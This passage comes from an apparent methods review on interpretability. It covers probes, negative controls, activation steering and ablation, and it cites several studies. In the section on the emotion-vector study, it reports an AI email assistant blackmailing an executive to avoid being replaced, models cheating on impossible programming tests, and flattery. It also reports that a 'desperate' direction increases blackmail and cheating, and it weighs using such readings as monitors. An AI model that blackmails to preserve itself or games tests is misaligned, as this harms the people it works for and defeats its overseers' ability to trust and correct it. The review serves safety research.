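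The control exposure can be a second probe, for a concept that should have no influence on the behaviour. The shop's team might fit a probe for whether a prompt mentions the weather, using positive examples that are longer than the negative ones, so that the reading also tracks length. Since both probes use the same activations, their readings may correlate even without a confounder. If they correlate at 0.5 and the real reading has an effect of 0.40, the weather reading will correlate at 0.20 with violations. The team should therefore test the weather reading while controlling for the real one, which reduces this 0.20 to zero. If an association remains, a confounder such as prompt length is a likely explanation, provided the weather concept has no effect on violations.

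## Changing the activations directly

Sensitivity analysis and negative controls can make a hidden confounder less plausible, but the prompt text still determines every end-of-prompt reading. If researchers change the activations while the model runs, the same prompt can have a high reading in one run and a low reading in another, which repeated sampling can't produce.

### Steering and ablation

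Steering adds a fixed vector to the activations h at a chosen layer and set of tokens. If v is a unit vector and α is the strength, the new activations are h + αv, and the projection v·h rises by α on every prompt. Ablation removes the component along v, giving h − (v·h)v, so the projection is zero on every prompt. Some researchers set the projection to its average instead, which is less likely to produce unusual activations.

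Suppose the shop's team samples 20 responses to each of its 120 prompts with the rule-breaking direction added and 20 with it subtracted. The assistant names a competitor in 26% of the first set and 14% of the second. Both sets come from the same prompts, so no feature of the prompt can explain the difference.

The direction may still mix several concepts. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the difference of means gave prompt length more weight than deception, so adding that direction raises the length coordinate more than the deception coordinate. If the behaviour depends only on the length coordinate, steering will change the behaviour, and the researcher may wrongly attribute the change to deception. The later layers receive activations like those from a longer prompt, even though the prompt's length has not changed.

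### What to compare a steered run with

Any large enough change to the activations can alter a model's behaviour, so comparing steered runs with unsteered ones isn't enough. *CogBias* (2026) steered models to reduce cognitive biases, then repeated the test with 100 random directions of the same size. In one Llama test, the learned direction lowered the bias score by 0.116, and the random directions lowered it by 0.087 on average. This gap between learned and random directions was the largest among eight combinations of model and direction, and it was not significant. Most of the apparent reduction in bias came from disrupting the model, although with 50 test samples per type of bias, the experiment could have missed a modest effect specific to the learned direction.

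Steering along a random direction can also shift the behaviour being measured. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered an OLMo model towards and away from story events labelled "social". At one strength, a random direction lowered the rate of these events by 6.6 percentage points. Compared with that random direction, steering towards social events raised the rate by 23.7 points and steering away lowered it by 17.8. Compared with no steering, the changes were about +17 and −24 points, so which of the two appears to have the larger effect depends on the baseline. The study used only one random direction, so it can't show how much the effect varies between random directions.

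Comparing a probe's direction with random directions is a fairly weak test. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.016 with any given concept's direction, so adding it barely changes how strongly the model represents that concept. The comparison therefore controls for the size of the change to the activations but not for related concepts.

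Researchers can control for a related concept by steering along that concept's direction. Suppose the shop's rule-breaking direction has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a direction for hostility, and only hostility affects violations, by 10 points per unit. Steering one unit along the rule-breaking direction then raises violations by 6 points, while steering one unit along the hostility direction raises them by 10. Steering along the part of the rule-breaking direction perpendicular to hostility has no effect. This last test is the equivalent of residualising the reading.

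*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses two other demanding controls. The first is a set of directions built in the usual way but from shuffled labels, much like Noël's content-free directions. The second is a set of random directions, scaled until they change the output on unrelated prompts as much as the learned direction does. The learned directions moved behaviour by an average of 0.124 on the study's scale (95% interval 0.105 to 0.144), while both controls and random directions of equal size had effects near zero.

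Researchers also need to check that the output is still coherent. If steering turns 30% of the shop's responses into gibberish and leaves the violation rate at 20% in the rest, the overall rate falls to 14% even though the assistant's conduct hasn't improved. Discarding the gibberish can bias the comparison, because steering affects which responses remain. It is better to lower the steering strength until incoherent responses are about as rare as they are without steering.

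The answer format can matter as much for steering as it does for probes. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) measured steering effects relative to random directions. The average effect was 4.94 with the original assignment of letters to answers and zero when the letters were reversed. The effect would have stayed the same if steering had acted only on the answer's meaning, and it would have changed sign if steering had acted only on the letter. An average of zero suggests a mixture of the two, or opposite results that cancelled out.

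### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) produced the 171 emotion vectors for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and combined probe readings with steering. The model wrote 12 stories per emotion on each of 100 topics. To calculate each emotion's vector, the researchers averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, averaged the results over all the stories for that emotion, and subtracted the average across emotions.

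Several steps limited confounding by content. The stories for every emotion used the same 100 topics, so a story's premise couldn't distinguish fear from pride. The instructions also banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms. The researchers then recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues, found the directions that accounted for half the variance in those activations, and removed these directions from the emotion vectors. They accept that some confounds from the dataset probably remain. For example, characters who feel fear still tend to have shaking hands and shallow breathing.

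Another experiment varied a single number in otherwise fixed prompts. The "afraid" reading rose as a user's stated dose of a painkiller increased towards a dangerous level. The vectors therefore respond to more than emotional vocabulary. But this result provides little evidence about whether the readings improve predictions of behaviour beyond what a description of the topic allows.

#### Preferences

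For the first behavioural test, the researchers wrote 64 activities in eight categories and asked the model to choose one activity from every pair, with each pair shown in both orders. They turned the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Across activities, the "blissful" reading correlated with the Elo score at 0.71 and the "hostile" reading at −0.74.

The activities range from being thanked to planning a terrorist attack, so their general subject could influence both numbers. An appendix lists the readings and the score for every activity, which makes a stratified check possible. The first row below comes from the paper, and the others are derived from the appendix.

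| Activities compared | "Blissful" and preference | "Hostile" and preference |
|---|---|---|
| All 64 | 0.71 | −0.74 |
| Within categories | 0.35 | −0.44 |
| Within categories, without "social" | 0.10 | −0.25 |

The correlations within categories are still significant, but they depend heavily on the social category, which groups being thanked and trusted with being criticised and doubted. Neither correlation is significant without it. Leaving out one category after seeing the data exaggerates this weakness, and the categories may also control for too much. One of them is "aversive", so holding category constant removes some of the emotional difference that the readings should detect. Even so, the raw correlations are a poor measure of how well the readings distinguish similar activities.

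In the steering experiment, the researchers used emotion vectors to steer the activations on the text of half the activities and left the other half unsteered. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of steered activities by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 212 points means winning about 77% of comparisons. Across 35 emotion vectors, the effect of steering with a vector had a correlation of 0.85 with that vector's original correlation with preference.

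Because the text of the activities stayed the same, this is much better evidence that the vectors influence the choices. But at the strength used, 0.5 (half the average size of the activations), the model responded to a request to describe defrauding elderly people with cheerful text about making someone's day brighter. Some of the change in preference may therefore have come from the model losing track of the activity. At a strength of 0.3, the model still described the fraud but called it "delightful".

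The results across layers are another reason to distinguish prediction from causation. Readings correlated with preferences about equally throughout the model, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers.

#### Blackmail and cheating on tests

The second test used an invented company whose AI email assistant learns that it will be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier snapshot of the model because the final one recognised the test so often that it did not blackmail anyone. They ran six versions of the prompt 50 times each. Versions with more blackmail had higher "desperate" readings and lower "calm" readings. With only six prompts, a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be significant, and any difference in wording between the prompts could explain the correlation.

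Steering the same model produced these rates of blackmail in one scenario:

| Vector | Subtracted (−0.05) | No steering | Added (+0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Desperate" | 0% | 22% | 72% |
| "Calm" | 66% | 22% | 0% |

(Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the 22% as the rate across a suite of scenarios.)

The strength here was a tenth of that in the preference experiment. Adding the vector raised blackmail and subtracting it eliminated blackmail, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation. However, the main text has no comparison with random vectors of equal size, and a small push along any direction that affects behaviour may have the opposite effect when reversed.

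Other emotion vectors serve as a partial control for related concepts. Adding either "happy" or "sad" lowered the rate of blackmail, so not every negative emotion has the effect that "desperate" does. The "angry" vector raised the rate at low strength but lowered it at higher strength, partly because the assistant exposed the affair to the whole company instead. This doesn't count as blackmail, so the lower rate alone would have looked like an improvement.

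The researchers measured how often the model cheated on seven programming tasks with tests that no legitimate solution could pass. The rate rose from about 5% with "desperate" steered at −0.1 to about 70% at +0.1. For "calm", it fell from about 65% to about 10% over the same range. Before the steering experiment, they had shown a transcript in which the "desperate" reading climbed after each failed test and dropped when a cheat worked.

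| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Preferred activities have higher "blissful" readings | Correlation over 64 activities |
| The "blissful" vector can raise preference | Intervention |
| Prompts with more blackmail have higher "desperate" readings | Correlation over six prompts |
| The "desperate" vector can raise blackmail and cheating | Intervention |
| "Desperate" readings rise as attempts fail | Observation of a transcript |
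| "Loving" readings accompany flattery | Observation of selected transcripts |
| The "loving" vector can increase flattery | Intervention |

Sofroniew and colleagues suggest using the readings as monitors during deployment. That proposal needs evidence that the readings predict behaviour in unsteered runs, with controls for the prompt. The steering results don't show how many bad runs a threshold on the "desperate" reading would catch, or how many false alarms it would raise.

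### Causal features on unfamiliar inputs

A reading might also predict behaviour more reliably if the variable it measures has a causal role. If a probe relies on a feature of the prompt that merely accompanies correct answers, it may fail when that feature changes. A variable the model uses to work out the answer should remain informative as long as the model solves the task in the same way.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this idea mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In one task, the model judges whether an item's price lies between two bounds, so the answer depends on two comparisons. To find where the model stores an intermediate result, they copied part of the activations from one run into another. If the answer changed as the copied result implied, this verified that the part had a causal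 role.

They then compared ordinary correctness probes fitted at the last prompt token with the same kind of probe fitted to the causal variable. Each probe, trained only on familiar prompts, predicted whether the model's answer would be right. The table gives their AUROCs on altered prompts.

| Task | Change to the prompt | Last prompt token | Causal variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price range | Currency format | 0.627 | 0.693 |
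| Price range | Typing errors | 0.840 | 0.862 |
| Choosing the right name | Language | 0.607 | 0.806 |
| Choosing the right name | Rephrased template | 0.444 | 0.665 |
| Recalling facts | Language | 0.808 | 0.910 |
| Recalling facts | Different worked examples | 0.858 | 0.917 |
| Exam questions | Option symbols | 0.784 | 0.784 |
| Exam questions | Distracting text | 0.694 | 0.694 |
| Following an instruction | Greater length | 0.830 | 0.828 |
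| Following an instruction | Rephrased template | 0.648 | 0.650 |

When the prompts change, the average score is 0.71 for the last token and 0.78 for the causal variable. On familiar prompts, the averages are 0.88 and 0.90, so the causal variable's advantage appears mainly on changed prompts. That advantage comes entirely from the first three tasks. On the other two, where researchers know less about how the model finds its answer, the scores at the two locations are almost identical.

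In a second method, Huang and colleagues copied the causal variable from a new run into several runs that the model had answered correctly, then checked whether the resulting answers matched the new run's answer. This method had the highest AUROC in eight of the ten tests, and it reached 0.856 for the changed currency format. In its basic form, it requires the model's answer to the new question, so it can check an answer but not predict it in advance. It also takes many more runs than a probe.

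Some activations in early layers strongly affected answers but predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. The comparison also favours causal variables in one respect, because finding them requires a correct account of how to solve the task, and nobody has one for deception or blackmail.

### When detection, steering and ablation disagree

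A direction that separates examples well may be useless for steering. Across 50 behaviours in *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), the distance between positive and negative activations explained 0.2% of the variation in how well steering worked. A sample of 50 behaviours is large enough for this result to rule out a strong linear relationship, but not a modest one.

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, compared detection with steering in six sizes of Pythia model at eight stages of training. Probes for a target variable reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 from the first stage onwards. Steering along the same directions had no more effect than steering along random directions in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and stage. In the other five, it made the correct answer less likely in four and more likely in one. About two such exceptions would be expected by chance.

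The first stage was step 1,000 of 143,000, when the models had learned little. A near-perfect probe at that point may have been reading the words of the prompt, so it isn't surprising that it failed to steer the models. Later in training, the models answered many of the questions correctly, but steering still had almost no effect.

Ablation results can conflict with both detection and steering results. In an informal experiment on refusal and flattery, described in a forum post without peer review, a difference-of-means direction in a Gemma-2 model detected refusal, and subtracting it made refusals rarer. Ablating it, however, raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points. The author then removed the largest source of variation within each class and refitted the direction. Ablating the new direction lowered the refusal rate by 17 points.

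According to the author, this happened because the first direction mixed refusal with something that accompanied it in the training data, such as formality or sentence length. A two-coordinate example shows how steering can succeed where ablation fails. Suppose the model refuses whenever the first coordinate exceeds 3, regardless of the second, and the probe direction is (0.6, 0.8). A request with activations (5, 0) has a projection of 3 onto this direction.

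- Steering by −5 moves the activations to (2, −4), and the model no longer refuses.
- Ablation moves them to (3.2, −2.4), and the model still refuses.

The steering vector was large enough to move the first coordinate below the threshold, even though most of it pointed in an irrelevant direction. Ablation removed only the component already present in the activations.

The forum experiment covers few models, and its results are not entirely consistent. According to the post, every direction detected its behaviour, but the AUROC listed for one of them is 0.49. An ablation may also fail because later layers rebuild the missing information or obtain it by another route.

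### Why conditional tests are still needed

Steering shows what a direction can do when it is amplified, which may differ from what it does in ordinary runs. The shop's model might respond to a strong push along its rule-breaking direction even if it never uses that direction when answering customers. Subtracting or ablating the direction on prompts that normally lead to violations tests ordinary use more closely, but the result can still be inconclusive for the reasons that apply to the refusal direction.

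Steering strength also matters. Suppose the readings on the shop's prompts have a standard deviation of 1, and steering by 8 raises the violation rate from 20% to 60%. If the effect is linear, a typical difference between two prompts changes the rate by about 5 points, but if the effect begins only above a strength of 5, ordinary differences don't change it at all. Researchers should include strengths within the natural range and report the effect of a one-standard-deviation change. Even extreme strengths can produce a null result, as in the self-report study, where steering that moved readings by many standard deviations barely changed later ratings.

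A null result can also come from a weak experiment, as in the reasoning-format study, which used 15 questions. Before concluding that a direction has no effect, researchers should check that steering moved the activations as intended and that the behaviour was common enough to change measurably.

A direction can influence behaviour even when its reading doesn't improve a forecast based on prompt length. A clean steering result therefore can't replace nested prediction on unsteered runs.

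Conversely, a reading can predict behaviour without causing it. Suppose the activations at layer 12 determine whether the assistant will name a competitor, and a trace of this remains at layer 30 that no later component uses. Ablating the trace would not change the response, but a probe could still read it and warn the shop before the response begins. To use the probe this way, the shop needs to know whether it still predicts violations on new prompts of the same length, topic and format. To prevent violations by editing activations, the shop would have to intervene at layer 12 or earlier.
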